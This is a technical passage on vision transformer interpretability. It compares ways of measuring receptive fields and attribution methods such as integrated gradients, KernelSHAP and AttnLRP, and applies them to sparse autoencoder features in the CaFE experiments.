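In *Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that takes tokens from the ninth layer of a vision transformer and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed vocabulary of "visual words", such as a bird's head or a car wheel. It then classifies the image from the words and the relations between them. To say that a word describes a part of the image, they needed to measure the token's receptive field, which is how much of the image the token covers.

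Their definition starts from a randomly chosen anchor token. Add a random vector ε of length one to some other token j at the input, run the network, and record the size of the change in the anchor's output:

Δ(j) = ‖f(z with ε added to token j) − f(z)‖

The receptive field is the distance from the anchor to the closest token for which Δ(j) is below a threshold δ, averaged over repetitions.

For a very short ε, this is closely related to a gradient. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the anchor's output with respect to token j, the output changes by approximately Jε. For a random direction, the expected squared length of this change is ‖ε‖²/D times the sum of the squared entries of J. Every output channel adds a nonnegative amount to this sum, so channels can't cancel and the perturbation test avoids the LayerNorm problem.

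A longer step can have effects that a gradient misses, such as switching on a unit that was just below its threshold or moving attention from one patch to another. Whether a step of length 1 is long depends on the token's length. If the entries of a 768-dimensional token have a standard deviation of 1, the token's length is about 28 and the step is under 4% of it. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same step is 36%. Because the first LayerNorm rescales the tokens, the test disturbs short tokens more than long ones, an effect unrelated to receptive fields.

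The noise's direction is also a problem, because random noise in a token doesn't correspond to any natural change in the image. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a typical overlap of only 0.036 with any given direction. If the anchor responds strongly to one property of a patch and weakly to everything else, most of the noise is in directions that barely affect it. Covering the patch with grey or replacing it with another patch might have a much larger effect.

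The most serious weakness is how the changes are converted into a radius. The radius is the distance to the closest token whose change falls below a threshold, so a single unimportant neighbour can determine it. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the four nearest neighbours produce changes of 0.5, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.05, perhaps because the fourth is blank sky. The measured radius is one patch, even if an object six patches away produces a change of 0.3.

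Averaging over many anchors doesn't remove this bias. If each patch independently has a 90% chance of influencing the anchor, all eight adjacent patches do so in only 43% of cases (0.9⁸). In the other 57%, the radius ends within the first ring, even though about 90% of the image's patches influence the anchor. Using the farthest token above the threshold instead would be just as fragile, because a single distant patch could stretch the field across the image.

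Zhang and colleagues chose the receptive field size they used from heat maps of the change, averaged over 64 Caltech-101 images for three sizes of DeiT. The larger changes lay mostly within 25 pixels of the anchor, so they treated each visual word as describing a region of 50 by 50 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, a radius of 25 pixels covers the anchor's patch and the eight around it.

Reading the radius off an average map avoids the problem of the single unimportant neighbour, but the maps show only the 96 by 96 pixels around the anchor, or 18% of the image. The test also disturbs one token at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding influence that many patches share. The 187 patches outside the three-by-three block could each have a small effect and still matter together. This is plausible because DINOv3's tokens changed considerably when Yu and colleagues cut off most of their distant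 patches at once. The 25-pixel radius is good evidence about where a single token has the most effect on these DeiT models, but much weaker evidence that a token describes only a 50-pixel square.

### Reducing a map to one number

Recent papers compute the map differently. Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *SF-Mamba*, square the gradients, while *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* follows the method of Huang and colleagues, which takes absolute values. Squaring gives more weight to the peak. For example, if a map of a 224×224-pixel image has the value 1 on a central 16×16-pixel patch and 0.02 everywhere else, squaring raises the central patch's share of the total from 20% to 93%.

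Some papers show only pictures of receptive fields and don't measure their size. *Vision-TTT* (2026) compares its own models with ResNet, DeiT and others this way. Pictures are enough for some questions. Yoshimura and colleagues asked whether information could flow backwards in networks that scan the patches in a fixed order. Their maps showed that in an earlier model the middle of the image received almost nothing from the lower part, and that their modification fixed this.

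Where papers do give a size, they use quite different definitions:

- *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) takes the standard deviation of the gradient map around its centre.
- *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) counts the pixels whose gradient exceeds 1% of the maximum.
- *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) finds the smallest window that holds at least 80% of an attention map, so it summarises attention weights and not gradients.

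Huang and colleagues use an integral. With M for the map, M_max for its highest value and E_r[M] for its average at distance r from the centre, their size is

(1/M_max) ∫₀ᴿ r · E_r[M] dr

For a Gaussian map that fits inside the image, this equals the variance σ². The other definitions also give fixed multiples of σ, or of σ² for a pixel count, so for Gaussian maps the choice of definition affects the scale but not the comparison between models. Vision transformer maps have a sharp peak on a broad background, and for that shape the choice can change the comparison too. The table applies each definition to the map described above, with the value 1 on the central patch and 0.02 elsewhere. It also includes the cut-off that Luo and colleagues chose for convolutional networks.

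| Definition | Source | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integral divided by peak, as the σ of an equivalent Gaussian | Huang and colleagues | 13 |
| Width of the region above 4.55% of the maximum | Luo and colleagues | 16 |
| Standard deviation along one axis | *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* | 58 |
| Width of the smallest central square holding 80% | *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* | 194 |
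| Width of the region above 1% of the maximum | *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* | 224 |

Some of this spread arises only because a standard deviation is always smaller than a full width. But the two cut-offs measure the same kind of thing and still differ by a factor of 14, with one excluding the entire background and the other including all of it.

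Dividing by the peak also makes the measured size depend on the peak's height. If the value on the central patch doubles and everything else stays the same, the integral falls from 165 to 103, so the field appears to shrink by more than a third even though the influence of distant pixels hasn't changed. This affects how to interpret the results for transformers trained on simulated retinal waves, whose measured fields grew more across layers when the models had trained on more images, from 10,000 up to 160,000. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* describes the size as reflecting variance, which is correct for a Gaussian map. For a map with a peak and a background, a larger size could mean more influence from distant pixels or a weaker peak. The published gradient maps do become visibly broader with depth, which favours the first explanation.

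Ratios of sizes are safer when the fields are close to Gaussian. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* found that the field in ResNet-50 grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next, near the factor of 2 by which the resolution falls.

A network with a larger effective receptive field isn't necessarily more accurate. In 2021, Kim and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the effective fields of nine pre-trained ResNets and related networks. ResNet-34 had the widest field, with a standard deviation of about 96 pixels, but the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-152's theoretical field was more than three times as wide as ResNet-50's (1,451 pixels against 427), but its fitted standard deviation was slightly smaller (about 60 pixels against 64).

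Sometimes "effective receptive field" refers to a calculated value rather than a measured one. *xT* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a value of 786,432 pixels for one model, calculated by multiplying the size of its image regions by factors for its architecture. Under the usual definitions, this is closer to a theoretical receptive field.

Reporting the share of total influence within a given distance avoids the need to choose a cut-off. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) does this for a different family of models, with a single fixed radius, because the overall scale of the gradients varied by orders of magnitude between models. One of those models had a local field after training although its wiring was global. For vision transformers, several distances would be better than one. In the example map, the central patch holds 20% of the total,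 the three-by-three block around it 24%, and a square half as wide as the image 40%. Readers can see both the peak and the background from these three shares, but not from a single size.

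## Tracing one token in one image: attribution methods

Averaging blurs any influence whose position changes from image to image, so an averaged map can't show what drives one token in one photograph. If a token in each image depends 60% on its own patch and 40% on one other patch, which is equally likely to be any of the remaining 195, the average over many images puts 60% on its own patch and about 0.2% on each of the others. A token that spread the 40% evenly over the other patches in every image would have the same average. The peak on a faint background in published maps could come from either pattern.

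Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*, objected that Luo and colleagues' measure ignores single instances, and computed a separate field for each vector in the network on each image. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim and colleagues gave the idea a general definition. With x for the image and F(x) for one chosen number inside the network, such as a sparse feature's activation at one token, the instance-specific ERF is

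iERF(x) = {(p, A(p | F, x)) for every patch or pixel p in x}

The definition does not specify how to compute A, the score for a patch's contribution to F. Han and colleagues, in their 2025 work on sparse features, treat the available methods as interchangeable, since each takes an image and a number and returns one score per patch. But different methods can give sharply different scores, so a map is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

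### Gradients and occlusion

Luo and colleagues' derivative fits the definition if one skips the averaging. With x_p for the pixel values of patch p,

A(p) = ‖∂F/∂x_p‖

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value and adds up the products within the patch:

A(p) = Σ x_i · ∂F/∂x_i, over the pixel values i in p

If F were linear, this would equal the amount F loses when the patch's pixels are set to zero. Deep networks are far from linear, and their gradients can change abruptly between two almost identical images. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) cite this effect, known as gradient shattering, as a source of noisy maps.

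Occlusion replaces the patch and runs the network again:

A(p) = F(x) − F(x with patch p replaced)

Replacing a patch with a grey square measures the effect of an actual change to the image and doesn't assume that F is linear. It needs one extra run per patch, or 196 for a standard image. However, the grey square is also image content, and other tokens will attend to it. If a feature responds to smooth, empty regions, covering a patch with grey may raise its activation, giving the patch a negative score that reflects the grey square more than the photograph.

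### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. It starts from a baseline image x′, often entirely black, and moves in a straight line to the real image x. The score of pixel value i is the average gradient along this line, multiplied by the total change in that pixel value:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

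A patch's score is the sum over its pixel values. The method's main property is completeness:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

By the chain rule, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ as α increases, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to 1 gives the total change in F. If the feature is inactive on the baseline, the patch scores therefore add up to its activation, and each score is a possibly negative share of it.

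In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. This sum can be inaccurate for sparse features, because a feature's ReLU may keep it at zero for most of the path. If a feature becomes active only at α = 0.96, just one of 20 evenly spaced steps falls where it is active. Comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) reveals the error.

Top-K SAEs cause a different problem that more steps won't solve. When a feature enters the top k, its activation jumps from zero to a positive value, and gradients don't capture that jump. If the feature enters at 2.0 and reaches 2.5 on the full image, the attribution scores account for only 0.5. Attributing the feature's pre-Top-K value instead avoids the jump.

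The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero regardless of how the network uses it. For a feature that detects black cats, the cat's pixels could score almost zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the mathematical case for integrated gradients. Several sets of axioms single out the straight-line version. The axioms include that two networks computing the same function should get the same scores, and that an input with no effect on the function should get zero. But each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so none of them shows that a straight line from a black image is the right comparison for a particular feature.

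### KernelSHAP

The Shapley value, from game theory, replaces the straight line with all possible orders of revealing the patches. In each order, every patch starts hidden and the patches appear one at a time. The Shapley value of patch p is the change in F when p appears, averaged over all orders. Calculating it exactly for 196 patches would require evaluating F for each of the 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) possible sets of hidden patches.

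*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by regression. It runs the network on a sample of partly hidden images and fits a model in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount. With S for the set of visible patches, the fitted model is

g(S) = β₀ + Σ βₚ, over the patches p in S

and the β values minimise

Σ μ(S) · (g(S) − F(S))², over the sets S

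The weights, in the form that *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives for d patches, are

μ(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|))

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, and with all sets included, the fitted βₚ are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when no patch or every patch is visible, which means that the fit must match F in those two cases. As with integrated gradients, the scores then add up to the difference between the full image and the blank one.

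For 196 patches, images with exactly one patch visible or exactly one hidden together carry about 17% of the remaining weight, while images with exactly half the patches visible carry about 0.2%. KernelSHAP therefore depends a good deal on how the network handles nearly blank images, which are unlike anything in its training data. It also takes a lot of compute, since a usable estimate for 196 patches needs at least several hundred runs of the network for one feature at one token.

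### A feature that needs both patches and one that needs either

Two toy features show how these methods differ. Each depends on two patches, reduced to single numbers x₁ = x₂ = 1, with 0 standing for a hidden patch. The first feature needs both patches:

F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The second needs only one of them:

F = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Both have an activation of 1 on the full image and 0 on the blank one.

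For the feature that needs both patches, a small increase in either input raises F by the same amount, so the gradients are 1 and 1. Hiding either patch removes the whole activation, so the occlusion scores are also 1 and 1. Along the path of integrated gradients, both inputs equal α, and F = max(0, 2α − 1) stays at zero until α = 1/2. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, which averages to 1/2 for each patch.

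For the feature that needs only one of the two patches, x₁ + x₂ = 2 is well above the ceiling of 1. The gradients are zero because small changes have no effect, and the single-patch occlusion scores are zero because the remaining patch is enough. Along the integrated gradients path, the gradient is 1 until the sum reaches the ceiling at α = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each patch again gets 1/2.

KernelSHAP gives the same scores as integrated gradients in both cases. With two patches, there are only two partly hidden images, each showing one patch, and they have equal weight. The scores must add up to 1 and the patches are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2.

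| Method | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Single occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| KernelSHAP | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

A relevant patch can score near zero in a gradient or occlusion map when other patches supply the same evidence. This must be common in photographs, where a texture such as grass can cover 50 patches and hiding any one of them makes little difference.

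Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP find the redundant patches, but they can't show whether a feature needs those patches together or responds to any one of them. If a map highlights an eye and a mouth equally, the feature could be a face detector that needs both, or it could respond to either one. Hiding each region alone and then showing each region alone would distinguish these cases. In the toy case, showing one patch on a blank image gives 0 for the feature that needs both and 1 for the feature that needs either.

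The scores also have different units. The occlusion scores of the feature that needs both add up to 2, although its activation is only 1, so they aren't shares of the activation. Viewers usually can't see this because researchers commonly divide each map by its maximum before displaying it, as Han and colleagues did in their 2024 comparison of methods. After this step, scores of 1 and 1 look the same as scores of ½ and ½. The division is more misleading for a saturated feature's gradient map, where values are close to zero everywhere, because it can make numerical noise look like strong evidence.

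### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, like backpropagation, but passes back portions of F's value instead of gradients. It sets the chosen unit's relevance to its activation, then divides the relevance of each layer's outputs among that layer's inputs, aiming to keep the total the same in every layer. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers.

For a linear layer with outputs yⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, the rule is

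R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢxᵢ · R(yⱼ) / (yⱼ + ε)

Each input, and the offset bⱼ, gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. In the toy SAE from the first section, the first feature's activation of 2.5 at the token (3, 0.4) came from 3 − 0.5, so the rule assigns a relevance of 3 to the token's first entry and −0.5 to the offset. The total is preserved only if the offset counts as an input, so the relevance that reaches the image can be larger or smaller than the activation.

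A nonlinearity such as ReLU has one input for each output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. Attention and LayerNorm are harder to handle, and Achtibat and colleagues mainly contribute rules for them.

**Softmax.** Let uⱼ be the scores of one query before the softmax and aⱼ the resulting attention weights. Then

R(uⱼ) = uⱼ · (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ · Σₖ R(aₖ))

This rule comes from replacing the softmax with its tangent at the current scores. The derivative of aₖ with respect to uⱼ is aₖ(1 − aⱼ) if k = j and −aₖaⱼ otherwise. Multiplying this derivative by uⱼR(aₖ)/aₖ and summing over k gives the rule. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0.

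The missing 0.76 goes to a constant term, which is treated like an offset. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because softmax has a built-in offset, giving every token a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero. Earlier variants assigned all the relevance to the scores, which can make the calculation numerically unstable.

**Attention weights times values.** The output of a head for token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Each term is a product of a weight and a value, and neither factor can claim the product for itself. AttnLRP splits its relevance equally. With c for the entries of the vectors,

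R(aᵢⱼ) = Σ_c aᵢⱼ · vⱼ(c) · R(oᵢ(c)) / (2oᵢ(c) + ε)

and the value vⱼ(c) receives the corresponding terms summed over the queries i. In the earlier example of two tokens that contribute 0.05 and 0.2 to a head's output, now treated as single numbers, an output relevance of 1 gives 0.2 to the first product and 0.8 to the second, and each factor gets half of its product's amount.

The half of the credit that goes to the attention weights continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A patch can therefore receive credit for influencing where a token attends, as well as for the content at that location. Attention rollout does not pass credit through the queries and keys.

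**LayerNorm.** Relevance passes through the division by the standard deviation unchanged:

R(input) = R(output)

The tangent method fails for LayerNorm. Multiplying a whole token by 1.1 barely changes the output, so the tangent attributes almost nothing in total to the token's entries. With a variance of 1 and the usual stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶, the tangent's constant term would absorb all but about a millionth of the relevance. Treating the standard deviation as a fixed number avoids this. Subtracting the mean is linear and follows the ordinary rule.

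Achtibat and colleagues found that attribution maps were much noisier for vision transformers than for language models. They reduce this noise by also replacing the rule for linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions.

The test of these methods uses a ViT-B/16 that classifies ImageNet images. It replaces parts of the input with a baseline value, once in order from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and records the model's output. The score is the area between the two curves, so a higher score means the method ranked the parts better. CP-LRP is an earlier variant that sends relevance only through the values, not through the softmax.

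| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule accounts for most of AttnLRP's lead. Adding it to CP-LRP raises the score by 3.53, while the new treatment of attention adds another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that tuning γ remains crucial for vision transformers. The test also uses class scores, and a rule tuned for those may not be the best one for a sparse feature in a middle layer. Still, AttnLRP outperforms KernelSHAP, which needs many runs, while using about as much compute as one backward pass.

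LRP has a theoretical weakness that integrated gradients and SHAP don't share. Its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). The toy feature that needs either patch is an example. If the network adds the inputs and then applies min(1, ·) as a nonlinearity, LRP passes the relevance of 1 back to the sum and gives each patch ½. If the network instead computes the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU outputs 0 on the full image, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to the patches.

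*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different attributions for equivalent computations, and confirms this in attention layers without a softmax. The rule splits relevance equally between two factors, so the result depends on how a longer product is grouped. If q = k = v = 2, then qkv = 8. Computing qk first gives v a relevance of 4, and q and k get 2 each. Computing kv first gives q the 4. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two products, so this particular regrouping isn't possible there, but the example shows that the equal split is a convention rather than a property of the function.

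Another gap is the treatment of position embeddings, which contain no image content. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore these embeddings, which violates conservation and loses a distinct kind of relevance. If a feature responds to something "at the top of the image", part of its activation comes from position, so a map that assigns all of the activation to patches will overstate the role of their content.

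### Sharing ratio decomposition

The methods so far explain a single number. Han and colleagues (2024) wanted a receptive field for a whole vector, meaning all the channels at one position of a layer. In a vision transformer, this vector is a token. Their method, sharing ratio decomposition, measures how much of a vector vⱼ came from each position i in the previous layer.

In a convolutional network, the vector just before a nonlinearity is a sum of parts, each of which depends on only one earlier position:

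vⱼ = Σᵢ v̂ᵢⱼ

The sharing ratio of position i is the inner product of its part with the whole vector, divided by the squared length of the whole:

μᵢⱼ = ⟨v̂ᵢⱼ, vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖²

The ratios sum to one because the inner product is linear:

Σᵢ μᵢⱼ = ⟨Σᵢ v̂ᵢⱼ, vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖² = ⟨vⱼ, vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖² = 1

For example, let vⱼ = (4, 3) be the sum of (4, 0), (1, 4) and (−1, −1). The squared length of vⱼ is 25, and the inner products of the three parts with vⱼ are 16, 16 and −7. The ratios are therefore 0.64, 0.64 and −0.28. The third is negative because (−1, −1) has a component in the direction opposite to vⱼ.

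The contributions add up correctly only if they include the layer's offset, so Han and colleagues divide it among the earlier positions in proportion to the length of their vectors. For the toy feature that needs both patches, the offset of −1 becomes −½ for each patch, and both ratios are ½.

The receptive field then follows layer by layer. The field of an input pixel is the pixel itself, and the field of any later vector is the weighted sum of the fields it draws on:

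ERF(vⱼ) = Σᵢ μᵢⱼ · ERF(vᵢ)

Suppose a first-layer vector has a field of 70% pixel A and 30% pixel B, and its neighbour has a field of 20% A and 80% B. A second-layer vector that combines them with sharing ratios of 0.5 each then has a field of 45% A and 55% B. Over many layers, this becomes the same sum over paths as in attention rollout, except that rollout's weights come from attention alone. Sharing ratios are computed from the incoming vectors, so they account for the size and direction of each contribution and can be negative.

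The method measures contributions before the nonlinearity because units that ReLU switches off also carry information. Han and colleagues demonstrated this by recording which units were on or off, and which inputs each max-pooling step selected, while a network processed a photograph. They then gave the network an empty image but forced the same pattern. ResNet-50 still classified 56.9% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 74.4% normally. The pattern alone must therefore contain much of the information the network uses to classify the image, and a method that measures only active units misses the evidence that switched the others off.

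The sharing ratio is zero for any part at right angles to the final vector, even when removing that part would change the vector. For example, if (−3, 4) is one of the parts of (4, 3), their inner product is −12 + 12 = 0, but removing that part would leave (7, −1). It may be the most important part for a sparse feature that reads the direction (−3, 4). Sharing ratios therefore describe where most of a token's final vector comes from, which isn't necessarily what activates one of its features.

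The published tests evaluate class maps that combine many fields, not single fields. Han and colleagues built these maps from the fields of the last layer, using weights based on Grad-CAM, an older method for convolutional networks, and evaluated them on 752 images. For ResNet-50, the highest point of the full-resolution map was on the right object in 95.3% of cases, against 94.6% for Grad-CAM. Another test hid 200 random pixels at a time and correlated the drop in the class score with the total attribution of those pixels. The full-resolution maps reached a correlation of 0.082 and Grad-CAM 0.128, while a 28 by 28 version of sharing ratios scored highest, at 0.142. All of these correlations are low, perhaps because 200 pixels are only 0.4% of the image, but they are no evidence that the sharper map is more faithful.

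The 2024 paper covers only convolutional networks and calls the extension to other architectures straightforward. In 2026, however, Kim and colleagues used sharing ratios only for convolutional networks and chose AttnLRP for vision transformers because they considered its token scores faithful. Decomposition into parts is less natural for attention. If the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is a sum with one part per token, but each weight depends on the query and, through the softmax, on all the keys. Sharing ratios computed with fixed weights would therefore leave out why the head attends to a patch.

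### From channel scores to patch scores

LRP assigns relevance to individual channels, so using AttnLRP to find a whole token's receptive field requires combining several hundred channel scores into one, and the method doesn't specify how. Sharing ratios were meant to avoid this problem.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two source positions and a target vector with two channels. The first source has channel scores of (1, −1) and the second has (0.4, 0.4).

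| Pooling | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sum of positive parts | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of the vector | 1.41 | 0.57 |

The signed sum ranks the second source higher, and the other three rank the first source higher. The table's last row is the pooling that Kim and colleagues chose for their vision transformer maps. The first source clearly affects the target, so a score of zero seems wrong as a measure of whether it has any effect. Whether it supports a particular property of the token depends on the property. If the scores are read as contributions to the two channels, a feature that adds the channels gets 0 from the first source and 0.8 from the second, while a feature that subtracts one channel from the other gets 2 and 0.

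Sharing ratios use one combination of channels, weighting each channel in proportion to its value in the final vector. This is a reasonable definition of "the token as a whole", but others are possible, and a few channels with very large values can dominate the result.

A sparse feature avoids this choice because its encoder row fixes the combination. Pooling is still necessary on the input side, where each patch has 768 pixel values or token entries, each with its own score. For integrated gradients, summing the signed scores has a clear advantage because the patch scores still add up to the change in activation. Pooling by the length of the score vector loses this property and makes a patch that suppresses a feature look the same as one that activates it. A paper that reports an iERF should therefore state the pooling rule along with the attribution method.

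### Classifiers that add up over tokens

Another approach is to change the model so that its output is a sum over patches from the start. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, did this for medical images. Their classifier ignores the final class token and takes a weighted average of the last layer's patch tokens eᵢ, with weights αᵢ that a small network computes from the tokens. A linear layer then gives the score for class c:

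ℓ_c = b_c + Σᵢ αᵢ · (W_c · eᵢ)

Each term is exactly one token's contribution, so this stage needs no estimation. A training penalty pushes the weights to concentrate on a few tokens.

But the terms belong to last-layer tokens, which already contain information from the whole image. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second model to map the terms back to the input. For each of the most heavily weighted tokens, the model takes the final token and its patch's original embedding and estimates a "context" vector, meant to represent what the final token contains beyond its own patch. They then compute the cosine similarity between this vector and each input patch's embedding, and sum the similarities over the selected tokens to form the map.

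Similarity doesn't measure influence, because two patches that look alike get nearly the same score even if the token attended to only one of them. The training objective also raises doubt, because one term rewards the context vector for being similar to the embedding of the token's own patch, although the vector is meant to capture what came from elsewhere. That term is there to make the vector comparable with input embeddings. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an approximate association, not a recovery of causal contributions.

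The SAP-ViT maps did fairly well in tests that add or remove patches in order of importance. The gap between the adding and removing scores averaged 0.216 over four datasets, compared with 0.143 for LIME (a regression method related to KernelSHAP), 0.132 for attention rollout and 0.055 for SHAP. LIME did better on chest X-rays for pneumonia (0.248 against 0.130), possibly because the evidence there covers larger areas. These comparisons vary both the method and the model, because the other methods explained an ordinary vision transformer while the SAP-ViT maps explained a model trained to rely on few tokens. On brain scans, removing the sparsity penalty lowered the gap from 0.333 to −0.060.

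The experiments also don't include a baseline that places each token's contribution at the token's own position, so it's unclear how much the back-mapping improves on ignoring the mixing. Each term αᵢ(W_c · eᵢ) is a single number, so integrated gradients or AttnLRP could trace it to the input as they would a sparse feature. That would test more directly where the evidence came from.

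## Finding the image evidence behind a sparse feature: the CaFE experiments

Researchers usually name a sparse feature by collecting the images or patches where it is most active and describing what these have in common. This activation-based labelling needs only forward passes, with no attribution method, and is often right. It can go wrong for non-localised features, which fire on tokens away from the image content that activates them. In 2025 Han and colleagues proposed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which looks for that content by applying attribution methods such as AttnLRP to a feature's activation.

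### When activation-based labelling works

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 features, on CLIP's ViT-B/16. To name a feature, they combine its activations over all the patches of an image into one score and look at the images with the highest scores. They then multiply each patch by the feature's activation there, so that only the active parts of the image remain visible. One feature was active on the bird in two pictures of hens in different styles, so "hen" is an obvious name for it.

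Stevens and colleagues look at the most active patches, and one of their examples shows why the choice of images matters. While searching DINOv2 for a feature that represents Brazil, they found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. If they had relied on a few hand-picked pictures, they would have mislabeled the feature.

They also test labels by changing a feature's activation. When they lowered a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is good evidence about what later layers do with the feature, but it provides little evidence about which part of the image activated it, because the later layers receive the same token wherever its content came from.

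*D-Scope* (2026), which studies transformers that generate images, still follows this practice. It finds the token where a feature is most active in each image, cuts out the patch centred on that token, and uses the collected patches as the feature's "visual evidence". This is correct only if the evidence is at the token's own position.

That assumption seems safe in early layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer in three vision transformers. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner inside a single patch but not to the same corner split across several patches, so it evidently depends on its own patch.

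A feature in layer 5 fires on the foreheads of many different animals. A patch of forehead contains little more than fur or skin, so the token presumably also carries information from the rest of the face. "Forehead" is still a good name because that is where the feature fires. Activation-based labelling can therefore work even when a feature's receptive field is much larger than one patch, as long as it fires on the thing it represents.

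They also asked people to rate how interpretable SAE features and single units of the network were, without telling them which was which. The SAE features scored higher in every layer. But these ratings measure whether people can find a description, and even an easily found description can be wrong about the cause.

### An earlier method: concept relevance propagation

Directing attribution at one internal unit predates CaFE. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) run layer-wise relevance propagation backwards from a class such as "dog". At one hidden layer, they set the relevance of every channel except a chosen one to zero. If that channel responds to fur, the resulting map shows where fur contributed to the prediction "dog".

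A channel has one unit at every position, and the class affects this map by determining how much each position counts. Suppose the fur channel has an activation of 4 on a dog's back and 1 on its ear, but the relevance for "dog" is 0.1 on the back and 0.9 on the ear. The map for "dog" then gives most of the weight to the ear, whereas a map that started from the activations would give four fifths of it to the back.

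The starting point matters much less for a single unit at a single position. The map is proportional to the relevance that the backward pass starts with, so starting from the class or the unit gives the same map up to a constant factor, provided the unit's relevance isn't zero.

Achtibat and colleagues also criticise choosing example images by activation, because a unit can be very active in an image without mattering much to the prediction. They instead choose the images where the unit is most relevant. That is sensible for finding out how a network uses a unit, but finding out what activates a feature doesn't require a class, and CaFE doesn't use one.

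### How CaFE works

With AttnLRP as the attribution method, the procedure is:

1. Run the image through the transformer up to the chosen layer and apply the SAE encoder to every token.
2. Choose a feature and a token where it fires. The feature's activation at that token is the target.
3. Start with a relevance equal to that activation and pass it back through the encoder to the entries of the token.
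4. Continue back through the transformer's layers to the input.
5. Combine the scores within each patch, which gives one score per patch.

Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP or plain gradients can replace AttnLRP without any other change.

The 2025 paper's formula does not specify which token to use, because it writes the target as a feature's activation on an image. The workshop poster by Han and colleagues labels each activation with both a feature number and a token position. The example maps start from the token with the highest activation.

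A feature that fires at 30 tokens therefore has 30 maps for the same image, but the published examples show only one. The choice of token could matter a good deal. If a feature's activation is 2.1 on a background patch and 2.0 on a face, the map starts from the background, and the feature looks non-localised because of a 5% difference. If the target were instead the sum of the activations, all four attribution methods would, with exact calculation, give the sum of the 30 maps.

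Because the target is a single number, CaFE only needs to pool the scores within each input patch, not across the target token's channels. For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues pool these scores by taking their vector length in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, which hides whether a patch activates or suppresses the feature.

All the experiments use CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers and divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Han and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer on 500 million patches from the ImageNet training set, about one and a half times the number in the whole set. They used Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained on several nested reconstructions at once.

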